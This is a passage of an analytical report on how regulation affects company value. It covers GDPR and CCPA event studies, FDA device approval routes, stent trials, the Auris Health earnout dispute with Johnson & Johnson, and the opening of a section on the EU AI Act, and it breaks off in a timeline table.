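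The FTC formally announced the settlement on 24 July, almost two weeks after investors had learned the sum. Facebook's shares rose another 1.1% that day, according to Banglanews24's *Facebook to pay record 5 billion for privacy lapses*. They rose by as much as 3.6% more that evening, but by then Facebook had reported higher sales than analysts expected (Kelleher, 2019, *Facebook Earnings*).

Facebook's shareholders had suffered their loss much earlier, on 19 March 2018, the first trading day after newspapers revealed what Cambridge Analytica had done. The shares fell by almost 7% that day, which reduced the company's market value by about $36 billion. An event study of the settlement alone would leave out this loss and make the affair appear to have raised Facebook's value. Studies of GDPR fines have the same problem, because investors often learn of a data breach months before the regulator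 acts. Earlier studies that Ford and colleagues review found average losses of roughly 1% to 3% when companies announced breaches.

### When the rule itself takes effect

*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) measured the GDPR's cost to companies that had not broken it by studying American shares in the week of May 2018 when the law became enforceable. The sample had 1,013 companies, and those in healthcare, banking and insurance were treated as unexposed because they already worked under stricter data laws. Exposed companies lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their value relative to unexposed ones. A summary by the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, puts the total loss at $42 billion to $76 billion.

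Investors had known the date for two years, so share prices should already have reflected most of the expected cost. If they reflected nine tenths of it, a further fall of 0.7% to 1.1% would imply a total cost of 7% to 11% of these companies' value, which is implausibly large. Investors may instead have learned something that week about how costly the law would be, which is how Jia and colleagues explain the drop in venture funding.

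The comparison group is another weakness. On 24 May, the day before the GDPR applied, President Trump signed a law that loosened the rules for small and mid-sized American banks. Financial companies may also have gained from the GDPR itself. *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Implementation* (Arcuri, 2020) found that the shares of 357 European financial firms reacted positively to it. *Regulation as opportunity* (2026) reports that revenue and operating income later grew more at large American lenders and payment networks with more business in Europe. If the GDPR raised the value of the comparison group by 0.5%, a gap of 0.9% would mean that the exposed companies lost only 0.4%.

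Motoki and Pinto also found a benefit. Exposed companies invested more and had about ten fewer data breaches a year, which saved between $205 million and $561 million annually. Even $561 million a year in perpetuity is worth only $5.6 billion today at a 10% discount rate, far less than the estimated loss in market value. After a breach, an exposed company's share price fell by up to 5.3% more than an unexposed one's. This estimate rests on just 62 breaches, but it is plausible because heavy fines make being caught more expensive.

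Other estimates vary widely. Lu and Liu (2025), in *How Valuable Are Consumers’ Digital Footprints?*, used option and share prices to estimate an average loss of 10% to 20% from the GDPR or California's privacy law for companies whose apps collect a lot of data. They also put the GDPR loss for big technology firms at only $0.44 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the first estimate because it would be far less than 1% of one such company's value. Chisam, Moffett and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy trade-offs in international markets*, studied ten privacy laws in 24 countries and found short-term losses followed by long-term gains, especially where enforcement was credible. The gains are consistent with customers coming to trust regulated companies, but event studies are much less reliable over long periods.

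### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed on 28 June 2018 and in effect from January 2020, lets people see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it. In *Does consumer privacy act influence firm performance in the retail industry?*, Patel, Oghazi and Arunachalam found that retail shares overall did not react meaningfully to its passage, but that retailers with more intangible assets, such as brands and software, gained value. In a student thesis, Hu found that digital advertising companies and data brokers lost value in the days around key dates in the law's development. The difference is plausible because the law restricts the sale of data, which is a data broker's business, while a retailer can collect data from its own customers.

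*Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2021) tested this idea on companies that offer products for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. It used customer reviews to measure how much data a company had gathered itself. After the law, listed companies with plenty of their own data gained value equal to 18% of the sample average, because rivals that bought data from others found it harder to compete.

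The next draft, *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* (2022), leads with a less favourable result. Companies with voice products had a return on assets 1.59% lower than their industry peers after the law, and those with small customer bases did worse, by up to 2.87%. Both drafts suggest that the law favoured companies that already had data, but the later one makes it doubtful that these companies gained in absolute terms.

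### Profits and sales

Company accounts avoid the problem of investors' expectations, though they measure what a company earned rather than what it is worth. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used the accounts of 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. The GDPR covers foreign companies that sell to European consumers, so they measured exposure by the share of each industry's output that European households bought in 2010. Their equation amounts to this:

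log(profit) = company + industry and year + δ·EU economy + β·(exposure × 2018 or later)

The first two terms set baselines, as in Jia and colleagues' equation, and the third accounts for the state of the European economy. In information and communication technology, β is −0.021, so profits fell by about 2.1% for each standard deviation increase in exposure. Sales did not change significantly, which suggests that compliance costs reduced profits. Across all industries, the effect on profits was not significant.

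This finding conflicts with that of Motoki and Pinto, who found that the sales of exposed companies grew about six percentage points more slowly after the law. The samples and comparison groups differ, and neither result is conclusive. Frey and Presidente also warn against reading their estimate as strictly causal. An earlier version of their paper, *The GDPR effect*, estimated that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average across the full sample, so the numbers depend heavily on the method.

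The costs appear to have been mostly temporary. Frey and Presidente found that one-off expenses rose by about 23%, but found no rise in operating expenses. They also estimate that wage bills rose by about 10%, but this estimate uses only a third of the data and is hard to reconcile with flat operating expenses. Profits began to fall behind in 2017, as companies prepared, and the effect was no longer significant from 2019, although data for that year are limited. For a company worth $100 billion that earns $10 billion a year, a permanent 2.1% fall in profits would reduce its value by $2.1 billion. If the fall lasted one year, the loss would be about $190 million, or 0.2%, which is too small for an event study of one company to detect.

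Small technology companies seem to have fared worse than large ones. When Frey and Presidente measured size by the number of employees, profits fell about two percentage points more at small companies. When they used total assets, only small companies had a significant loss, but when they used sales, there was no difference. Their data over-represent large and old companies, so we can learn little about start-ups from the test. Few smaller rivals could have matched Facebook, which reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers because of the GDPR, according to VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*.

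### What a buyer deducts

A takeover can put an explicit price on a privacy failure. In July 2016 the American telecoms company Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for $4.83 billion. Yahoo then disclosed two thefts of user data, one affecting at least 500 million accounts and the other more than a billion. In February 2017 the companies cut the price by $350 million, or 7%. The part of Yahoo that Verizon did not buy also agreed to pay half of the later costs of customers' lawsuits and most government investigations. It would pay all the costs of shareholder lawsuits and any investigation by the American securities regulator.

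The $350 million understates what the sellers gave up, because they also kept much of the legal risk. It covers the risk of losing users as well as legal penalties, since Verizon was buying Yahoo for its users and some of them might leave. No privacy rule had changed, so the cut measures the cost of the breaches under existing law. A buyer that discovers a breach after the purchase cannot renegotiate the price in this way. Marriott's British fine was for a breach that began in 2014 at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought two years later without knowing about the breach.

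## Medical device approval rules and investment in new devices

Medical device law can forbid a company from selling a product until a regulator or certifier approves it, whereas privacy law lets a company sell first and holds it accountable for its conduct later. A start-up with a new heart valve earns nothing before approval, so its investors must value a product that may never reach a patient. American device rules have also changed product by product since 1976, while the GDPR took effect everywhere on one day, so device rules give researchers many small natural experiments instead of one large one.

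### Classes and routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages. It contains 47% of devices, and 95% of those are exempt from the regulatory process, according to the FDA. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps, and Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, such as pacemakers.

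According to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device has no predicate and starts in Class III whatever its risk, according to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. If the risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request to have the device placed in Class I or II. Rivals can then use that device as their predicate.

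The FDA's fees for the 2027 fiscal year, listed in its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, are small compared with the cost of gathering evidence. The usual source for that cost is *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), an industry survey of just over 200 companies about what they had spent on meeting FDA requirements and how long they had waited.

| Route | FDA fee (small business) | Reported cost | Reported wait, US | Reported wait, Europe |
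|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 ($7,163) | $24 million | 31 months | 7 months |
| De Novo | $191,020 ($47,755) | – | – | – |
| PMA | $636,732 ($159,183) | $75 million | 54 months | 11 months |

The reported waits are measured from a company's first contact with the regulator, so they include time spent preparing the application. The respondents were mostly early-stage companies describing their own costs, and they stood to benefit from lighter rules. The figures are also 16 years old.

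Europe had a much lighter system at the time of the survey. Under a 1993 directive, private organisations called notified bodies certified devices, and each manufacturer could choose its own. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, explain that manufacturers had to show safety and performance but not effectiveness, which America required. One certificate allowed a device to be sold throughout the EU. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, kept the notified bodies but demands more data on high-risk devices before and after they go on sale.

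### The price of going first

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waits longer than the companies that follow it. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) estimated the difference at 7.2 months, or 34%. The 34% is a logarithmic coefficient, like the one in Jia and colleagues' working paper, and corresponds to a wait about 40% longer. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), used 847 approved devices, submitted between 1977 and 2007, in 249 of the FDA's narrow product codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one submitted after that device was approved, adjusting for the company, the medical specialty, the year and any priority review.

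Stern found little sign that unfamiliar technology causes the delay. Among 183 heart devices, being first in a product code added 5.3 months to approval, after allowing for whether the FDA had already approved a device with the same function. There was no measurable added delay for devices that were the first with their function. New types of implantable defibrillator, for example, waited longer although the FDA had been approving defibrillators for years.

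The delay seems to come instead from the lack of agreed rules on what an application should contain. After the FDA published such guidance for nine product codes, approval times fell by 6.1 months in Stern's most cautious estimate, which is based on only 15 later approvals. The guidance appeared between 2008 and 2010, near the end of the data, so slow applications may still have been awaiting a decision. That would make approval times after the guidance look shorter than they were.

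Delaying all of a device's cash flows by 7.2 months lowers their present value by about 6% at the 11.5% discount rate that Stern borrows from biotechnology. Stern's own estimates are similar, at either a capital cost of at least $6.7 million or a loss of 8% of lifetime revenue. The revenue estimate is weaker because it relies on a report by the device maker Medtronic that 38% of its sales came from products less than three years old, which is not the same as the share of a typical device's lifetime sales made in its first three years.

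Small companies should find such a delay harder to bear. Stern defined a financially constrained company as one that is private, has revenue of no more than $500 million and does not belong to a larger group. These companies made up 7% to 17% of pioneers in heart devices and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how the definition treats later acquisitions. Their share was lower among pioneers under each version of the definition, but none of the differences is significant at the 5% level. In drugs, where Stern found that pioneers are approved slightly faster than followers, small companies made up 36% to 55% of pioneers, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

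The reluctance to go first may not extend to lower-risk devices. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests. Small businesses made up 51% of the 510(k) submitters but 81% of the De Novo submitters, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The FDA defines small businesses differently than Stern does, and nobody knows how many more requests there would have been under lighter rules. Still, small companies are willing to go first when they can avoid a PMA.

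Pioneers also get a period without competitors in return for the wait. In Stern's data, this period averaged 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. Rathi and colleagues (2023), who studied devices approved between 2001 and 2018, found a median gap of 25.6 months between the first device of its kind and the second. A quarter of the second devices arrived within six months and another quarter took more than six and a half years, so investors can hardly count on a long monopoly.

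### When the FDA loosened its rules

Stern's data cover only devices that won approval. Measuring how many devices the rules discourage requires a change in the rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. The FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including a type of soft contact lens, and dozens from Class II to Class I. Rogers used a difference-in-differences design to compare each with similar types that stayed in the same class. The groups had followed similar trends for the decade before the change.

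| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | 600% more, counted in FDA submissions | 72% more, counted in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

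The rise in new companies looks smaller in absolute terms. A Class III device type attracted one new company every ten years before the change and about seven every ten years afterwards. The fall in prices is uncertain because Rogers had no device prices. Rogers instead used insurers' payments for procedures, and used a language model to identify which procedures depended on which devices. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%.

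After devices moved to Class II, companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Knowing how to get a device through a PMA had therefore been protecting established companies from competition. The smallest companies also increased their patenting the most. These results agree with Stern's finding on pioneers and are considerably stronger evidence, because Rogers could observe what happened after the PMA requirement was removed.

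Rogers attributes the improvement in safety, the most surprising result, to legal liability. A company whose device had passed FDA review could cite the review as a defence when injured patients sued, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. In 2015 the FDA eased the rules for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change. Because the lighter approval rules came with heavier liability, the results are a poor guide to the effects of removing both review and liability.

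The effects of moving devices from Class III to Class II do not apply to every device, because the FDA chose types that it already considered relatively safe, and most had been on the market for a long time. Rogers estimates that such a move increases the share of serious incidents until the technology is about 30 years old. That threshold is rough because there are so few moves to study, but it suggests that testing is worth more when a technology is new than when it is old.

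Rogers also estimates how much investors valued each patent from the rise in its owner's share price when the patent office announced the grant, in effect a very small event study for each patent. By this measure, one contact lens patent was worth $930 million, and the average value doubled after a move from Class III to Class II. However, Rogers counts a year without patents as a zero. If a device type had patents in half the years before the change and in every year after it, the average would double even if no single patent was worth more. The increase in the number of patents is better evidence that companies saw an opportunity.

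### What the tests buy

Having fewer devices to choose from may be worthwhile if doctors know which ones work. Grennan and Town studied this trade-off in coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. Their data covered monthly prices and quantities at about 800 American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013, before the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). An average of 39 stents were available in the European market, compared with 11 in the American one. Stents that reached both markets arrived in America 10 months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the newer kind that releases a drug.

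American doctors knew more about the stents available to them. In America, 86% of stents had a published trial before they went on sale, compared with only a fifth in Europe. A stent with published trials had typically been tested on 1,313 patients by the time it entered the American market, compared with 280 for the European market.

European doctors could read the results of American trials, so Grennan and Town could test whether the extra information mattered. They tracked stents that were already on sale in Europe while the manufacturers ran trials for the FDA. Over two years, use of these stents rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who were examined but received no stent, compared with about 1.6-fold for stents outside the American trials. Differences in use between products also shrank by more than half among the trial stents but barely changed among the others, as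 one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. To check for other explanations, they also looked at balloons, which are used in the same arteries and face similar rules on both continents.

Evidence can also destroy a product's value. Johnson & Johnson acquired a stent called CoStar when it had shown promising results in small samples but had not yet gone through its main American trial. That trial showed that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed. A buyer can limit this risk by making part of the price depend on approval.

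Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best. The published version, Grennan and Town (2020), concludes that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, while Europe should have required more testing. According to the working paper, making European trials at least six months longer would have raised the combined benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers there by 5% to 8%.

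This is compatible with Rogers's findings. The stent model takes the invention of new products as given, so it leaves out companies that never start because approval costs too much. Rogers counts those companies but leaves out the value of what doctors learn from trials. Stents also changed constantly during the period, whereas many of the devices Rogers studied were mature, with little left to learn about them.

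### Where companies launch first

Under the old European directive, every stent in the sample that won FDA approval was on sale in Europe first. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that the main American trial lasted a median of three years for 27 innovative devices approved between 2006 and 2013. A company could pay for the trial with money it earned in Europe during those years.

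The MDR weakens that strategy because it raises the cost of entering Europe while American rules stay much the same. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024) cites a study in which device makers reported higher costs, unclear requirements and delays caused by a shortage of notified bodies. Some had cut their product range, failed to bring new products to the EU or withdrawn devices from it. Smaller companies said the regulation threatened their survival.

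The EU's AI Act adds to the requirements that makers of medical software already face under the MDR. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 academic studies and found that overlapping and unclear rules were the most common complaint. Europe had no harmonised technical standards for AI devices, and some companies were using FDA guidance to work out how to satisfy European law. If Stern is right that missing guidance causes much of the delay for new devices, companies have a reason to start in America. However, the review counts how often researchers mention a problem and doesn't measure the resulting delay or expense.

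All this makes a shift towards launching first in America likely, but it is weak evidence that a large one has happened. The complaints come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. Withdrawing an old product from Europe is also a different decision from launching a new one elsewhere, and may only mean that the product sold too little to justify a new certificate. To measure the shift, researchers would need launch dates by country, like those Grennan and Town collected for stents, for comparable devices before and after 2021.

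### What approval is worth to its holder

An event study of FDA approvals captures only a small part of what approval is worth because, as with laws that investors anticipate, little uncertainty remains by the day of the decision. According to Stern's thesis, the FDA rejected almost no devices that had completed the PMA process, and none in the years just before 2014. If investors put the chance of approval at 95%, the company's value rises on the day of approval by only 5% of what approval is worth. Most of the gain comes earlier, with the trial results.

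A recall comes as more of a surprise, but it combines the regulator's action with the discovery that the product is faulty. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) point out in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* that a recall can also help competitors. Using competitors as the comparison group will therefore overstate the recalling company's loss.

A start-up that spends $24 million on clearance has to raise the money first, so cleared companies would have more funding than others even if investors placed no value on clearance. The same problem applies to clinical evidence, because companies also have to raise money to pay for trials. A convincing study would have to compare what similar companies raised after the clearance decision, or use a rule change that altered which companies needed clearance. Aboy and colleagues argue that meeting strict rules can give makers of medical AI a competitive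 advantage if it wins the trust of doctors and patients. The stent data support the idea that doctors respond to evidence, but they don't show that a certificate alone would persuade them.

Approval can greatly increase a company's value even while the approval requirement reduces investment in the field. Suppose a device would bring its only supplier profits with a present value of $200 million. Trials and approval cost $75 million, and the chance of success is one in two. The expected profit is $100 million, $25 million more than the cost, so investors fund the project. Once the company has spent the money, it is worth $100 million, and success doubles that. If a second device had the same cost and chance of success but a smaller market, with profits worth $140 million, its expected profit would be $70 million, less than the cost, and nobody would develop it. A study of approved companies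 would include the first company's gain but not the lost investment in the second device.

Each project that investors abandon also leaves the remaining companies with less competition, which makes approval even more valuable. The testing requirement can increase investment only if testing raises demand by more than it costs. European doctors did use more of the stents that went through American trials, so testing does raise demand. For the older device types that Rogers studied, the cost of approval evidently mattered more, since companies rushed to enter the market when that cost fell. For a new kind of device that doctors know very little about, the increase in demand could matter more.

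## The Auris Health acquisition and the price of regulatory approval

When a large company buys a start-up whose product still needs approval, it often agrees to pay a set additional amount if the product is approved. Lawyers call this payment an earnout if the start-up is private. Shareholders of a listed company may instead receive a contingent value right, which pays out on the same kind of event. These payments let the two sides make a deal even when they disagree about the odds of approval. A founder who is 90% sure of approval and a buyer who thinks it only 50% likely will struggle to agree on an upfront price. But both can accept a promise of $100 million on approval, which the founder values at $90 million and the buyer at $50 million.

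### Pricing a milestone

The expected price of a company sold on these terms is

expected price = upfront payment + p·M/(1 + r)^t

where M is the milestone payment, p the chance of earning it, t the number of years until then and r the discount rate. Suppose a buyer pays $300 million upfront and promises another $100 million if the FDA clears the product within four years. Clearance is 85% likely and would take two years, and the discount rate is 10%. The milestone is worth $85 million divided by 1.21, or about $70 million, so the expected price is $370 million, although the companies will probably announce a $400 million deal.

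If the FDA required a stricter route, with a 50% chance of success and an extra year of waiting, the milestone would be worth only $38 million and the expected price would fall by 9%. If the stricter route took five years, the product would miss the deadline, so the milestone would be worth nothing and the expected price would fall by 19%.

If the rule changes after the companies have signed, the sellers bear this loss. The buyer may save the $100 million, but it has to pay for extra trials and wait longer before it can sell a product. A buyer that knew of the stricter route before signing would therefore also lower its upfront offer, so the fall in the milestone's value understates the full cost of the rule.

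Both sides made this calculation when Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American healthcare company, bought the surgical robotics company Auris Health in 2019. The court ruling in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024) gives their figures for one $100 million approval milestone. Both estimated an 85% chance of meeting it. Auris's financial adviser used a discount rate of 10.5% and valued the milestone at $58.0 million, while J&J used 9.5% and valued it at $63.7 million. The different rates explain only about $2 million of the $5.7 million gap, and the rest implies that J&J expected to pay about eight months sooner than Auris's adviser did.

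### What Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay

Auris had two robots. The FDA had already cleared Monarch, which guides a flexible scope into the lungs, but iPlatform, a robot for abdominal surgery, was still a prototype. J&J's own surgical robot project, Verb, was well behind schedule, and J&J wanted a competitor to the da Vinci robot made by the market leader, Intuitive Surgical.

J&J opened in January 2019 with an offer of $3 billion upfront and $2 billion in contingent payments. Auris asked for $3.9 billion and $3.5 billion. In February they settled on $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion later, so 41% of the maximum price was contingent. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the ruling on appeal, lists the ten milestones:

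| Milestone | Payment | Deadline (end of year) |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | $400 million | 2021 |
| iPlatform: four broader groups of procedures | $150 million each | 2023 |
| Either robot: a gastrointestinal procedure | $150 million | 2023 |
| Monarch: urinary tract procedures | $100 million | 2020 |
| Monarch: destroying diseased soft tissue | $100 million | 2022 |
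| Total robot sales of $575 million | $500 million | 2022 |
| Total robot sales of $1.65 billion | $500 million | 2024 |

The eight approval milestones, worth up to $1.35 billion, all required 510(k) clearance, the route for devices similar to one already on sale. Six of them, worth $1.15 billion, came to depend on iPlatform. Averaging the two companies' forecasts gives a 75% chance of earning the $400 million milestone and an 80% chance for each of the other five. At those probabilities, the expected payment for the six was $900 million before discounting.

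### When the FDA changed the route

In October 2018 the FDA told Auris that it was unclear whether 510(k) was appropriate for iPlatform, though it later reassured the company. In August 2019, four months after the deal closed, the agency told J&J that new surgical robots could no longer use 510(k). In January 2020 it confirmed that iPlatform could use the De Novo route for novel devices, avoiding premarket approval.

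Estimates of how much harder De Novo would be than 510(k) varied widely. J&J later argued in court that De Novo applications have at best a 50% chance of success, against about 85% for 510(k). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of the Chamber of Commerce* (2025), from a business lobby that supported J&J, described 510(k) as roughly three times cheaper, four years faster and more than twice as successful. But in 2019 J&J's staff had projected a delay of only sixty days for iPlatform. The FDA had already asked for extensive clinical data under 510(k), so De Novo required little extra work. Auris had also left five months to spare before the first deadline.

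These estimates have very different effects on the $370 million company in our example:

| Assumed effect of the stricter route | Value of the $100 million milestone | Fall in expected price |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty days longer, same odds (J&J's staff, for iPlatform) | $69 million | 0.3% |
| No delay, 50% odds (J&J in court) | $41 million | 8% |
| Four years longer, half the odds (U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | Nothing, since it misses the deadline | 19% |

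The larger estimates come from averages across many devices. Devices that go through De Novo are novel by definition, and some would have taken longer or failed under any route. The staff's projection is better evidence about a single product.

In April 2020 J&J nevertheless wrote the milestone payments down to zero, citing the FDA's switch to a stricter approval route, and recorded a gain of $983.6 million. The switch raised J&J's reported profit because the company no longer expected to owe the payments.

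J&J's own decisions did more than the FDA's to make iPlatform fail. Within days of closing the deal, J&J organised a contest between iPlatform and Verb, in which surgeons performed seven procedures with each robot. More than 80 Auris employees stopped their planned work to prepare for it. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects and moved over 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. It also insisted on starting with a complex gastric bypass instead of the simple procedures that would have earned the first $400 million. J&J's executives knew that merging the projects would cause delay, and noted that the plan looked better once they accounted for its effect on the contingent payments. J&J shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

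### A billion-dollar judgment, reduced on appeal

Auris's former shareholders sued in October 2020, and in September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded them just over $1 billion including interest. J&J had promised to pursue the milestones as it would for one of its own priority devices, but Vice Chancellor Will found that it had repeatedly obstructed them. The damages for breach of contract were $900 million, the amount the companies had expected the iPlatform approvals to be worth. Because neither side had foreseen the FDA's change, Will also ruled that J&J should have pursued De Novo clearance once 510(k) was unavailable.

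The court awarded the shareholders another $60.9 million for J&J's fraud. During the negotiations, J&J's chief executive described Monarch's $100 million soft tissue milestone as so certain that it was effectively an upfront payment. J&J did not mention that a patient had died in a trial of the catheter the milestone depended on, or that the FDA was investigating. The award is the average of the $58.0 million and $63.7 million valuations.

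On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this decision but removed the award for the $400 million milestone. Justice LeGrow reasoned that the contract specified 510(k) clearance. The FDA's earlier warnings had made a change of regulatory route foreseeable, she reasoned, so Auris could have negotiated protection against it. The five other iPlatform awards survived because the robot, once it had De Novo clearance, could have served as the comparison device for its own later 510(k) applications. The contract damages fell from $900 million to $600 million. With the fraud damages and interest, the final judgment on 26 January came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders.

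The sellers thus lost $300 million in damages over a change that J&J's staff expected to cause a sixty-day delay. That loss reflects the wording of the contract more than the burden of De Novo review. *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky For Buyers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the ruling reduces the risk for buyers who agree to contingent payments. Sellers can respond by asking for milestones that any form of approval would satisfy, but buyers will probably want a lower price in return.

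### How typical the deal was

Most of the available statistics come from SRS Acquiom, a company that represents selling shareholders after takeovers. SRS Acquiom (2019) covered 163 life sciences deals with contingent payments. The buyers agreed to pay a total of $39.6 billion upfront and up to $37.5 billion in contingent payments. The contingent payments were 49% of the maximum total, a slightly larger share than in the Auris deal.

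Such payments have since become more common in device acquisitions. Foley Hoag's *The Rise Of Contingent Value* (2026), a law firm's article based on SRS Acquiom's data, reports them in 84% of private device acquisitions between mid-2023 and mid-2025, up from 59% in the previous two years. The article says all 466 deals closed in the later period, but SRS Acquiom gives the same number for a 15-year period, so the two percentages must rest on far fewer deals. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) puts the share for technology companies at 22% in 2025, up from 14% in 2014–2022.

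Sellers have collected little of this money so far. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports that buyers have paid $9 billion of a potential $95.1 billion across 342 deals, though many of the milestones are not due yet. Sellers had achieved 22% of the milestones that had come due in drug company deals by mid-2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*. SRS Acquiom's 2026 summary gives the same 22% for life sciences as a whole, including devices, but this appears to be a labelling error.

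An older analysis by SRS Acquiom found that buyers had paid 50 of 113 development milestones, or 44%. At that rate, the iPlatform approvals would have been worth about $506 million rather than $900 million. The comparison is rough because development milestones include more than approvals, and some go unpaid because the buyer neglects the product, whereas the damages in the Auris case assume that J&J would have made a proper effort. Still, the gap suggests that both companies' forecasts were optimistic. Auris had reason to think highly of its own product, and J&J's executives needed their board to approve the purchase.

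SRS Acquiom has a commercial interest in these numbers, since low payout rates give sellers a reason to hire a professional representative. The law firms that publish such figures have a similar interest, because they sell advice on the same kind of contract. SRS Acquiom's data also cover only the deals it worked on, and outsiders can hardly check the data because few of the contracts are public.

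### Buying before or after approval

Comparing what buyers pay for companies before and after approval is a misleading way to measure the value of approval, because the companies bought afterwards are the ones that succeeded. Suppose ten identical start-ups each have a 50% chance of approval and would be worth $200 million with it and nothing without it. Ignoring the time spent waiting for a decision, a buyer would pay $100 million for any of them beforehand. Afterwards, five sell for $200 million each, and the other five never appear in the takeover data. The average price has doubled, although the ten companies together are still worth $1 billion.

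The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because buyers may compete to acquire the most promising companies early. J&J hurried its bid for Auris after learning that its rival Medtronic was interested. Contracts with approval milestones avoid part of this problem, since they specify what the same company's owners would receive with and without approval. But the difference between the two amounts is only the sellers' share of what approval is worth, because the buyer keeps the product's later profits.

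Much of a company's price may still be contingent after its first clearance. Zimmer Biomet, an American maker of joint implants, agreed to buy Monogram four months after Monogram's AI-guided robot for knee replacement received 510(k) clearance (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). Monogram's shareholders got $4.04 a share in cash and a right to as much as $12.37 more by 2030, so three quarters of the maximum price was contingent. The cleared robot was only semi-autonomous, and Monogram was also developing a fully autonomous one. The $12.37 depends on development, regulatory and revenue milestones, so it is not a price for approval alone.

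Contingent payments also make it harder to compare acquisition premiums between regulated and unregulated technology. If a listed company's shares trade at $10 and a buyer bids $12 in cash plus a contingent right worth up to $6, the premium is 20% counting only the cash and 80% counting the maximum payment. If the full $6 has a one-in-three chance of being paid, the expected premium is 40% before discounting. Since contingent payments are much more common in device deals than in technology deals, counting them at face value would overstate how much buyers value regulated companies.

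A comparable contract for an AI developer would need a milestone like FDA clearance, such as a regulator's approval of a particular model by a particular date. SRS Acquiom's 22% for technology companies includes contingent payments of every kind, so it can't be used to tell whether any depend on such a decision. SRS Acquiom also reports that venture-backed technology companies have recently sold with fewer contingent payments, which it links to demand for young AI companies. A seller with several bidders can insist on cash, so an all-cash purchase of an AI developer would be poor evidence that the buyer sees little regulatory risk. The buyer may have lowered the upfront price to account for that risk.

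## The EU AI Act and share prices

Few takeover contracts are public, so share prices are better evidence of the cost of AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, is the obvious one to study. It has passed through many public stages since 2021, and each gave investors a chance to reprice the companies it covers.

### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. The remaining systems face light rules or almost none.

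A company that offers a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and keep detailed records. Fines can reach €35 million, according to JURIST's *EU Parliament passes first-ever AI regulatory act* (2024), or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Digital Journal. The maximum under the GDPR is 4%.

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build other products. These providers must document how their models work, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act applies to any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the Act therefore burdens American companies most, as the main suppliers of these models and systems.

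The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a provisional deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act |
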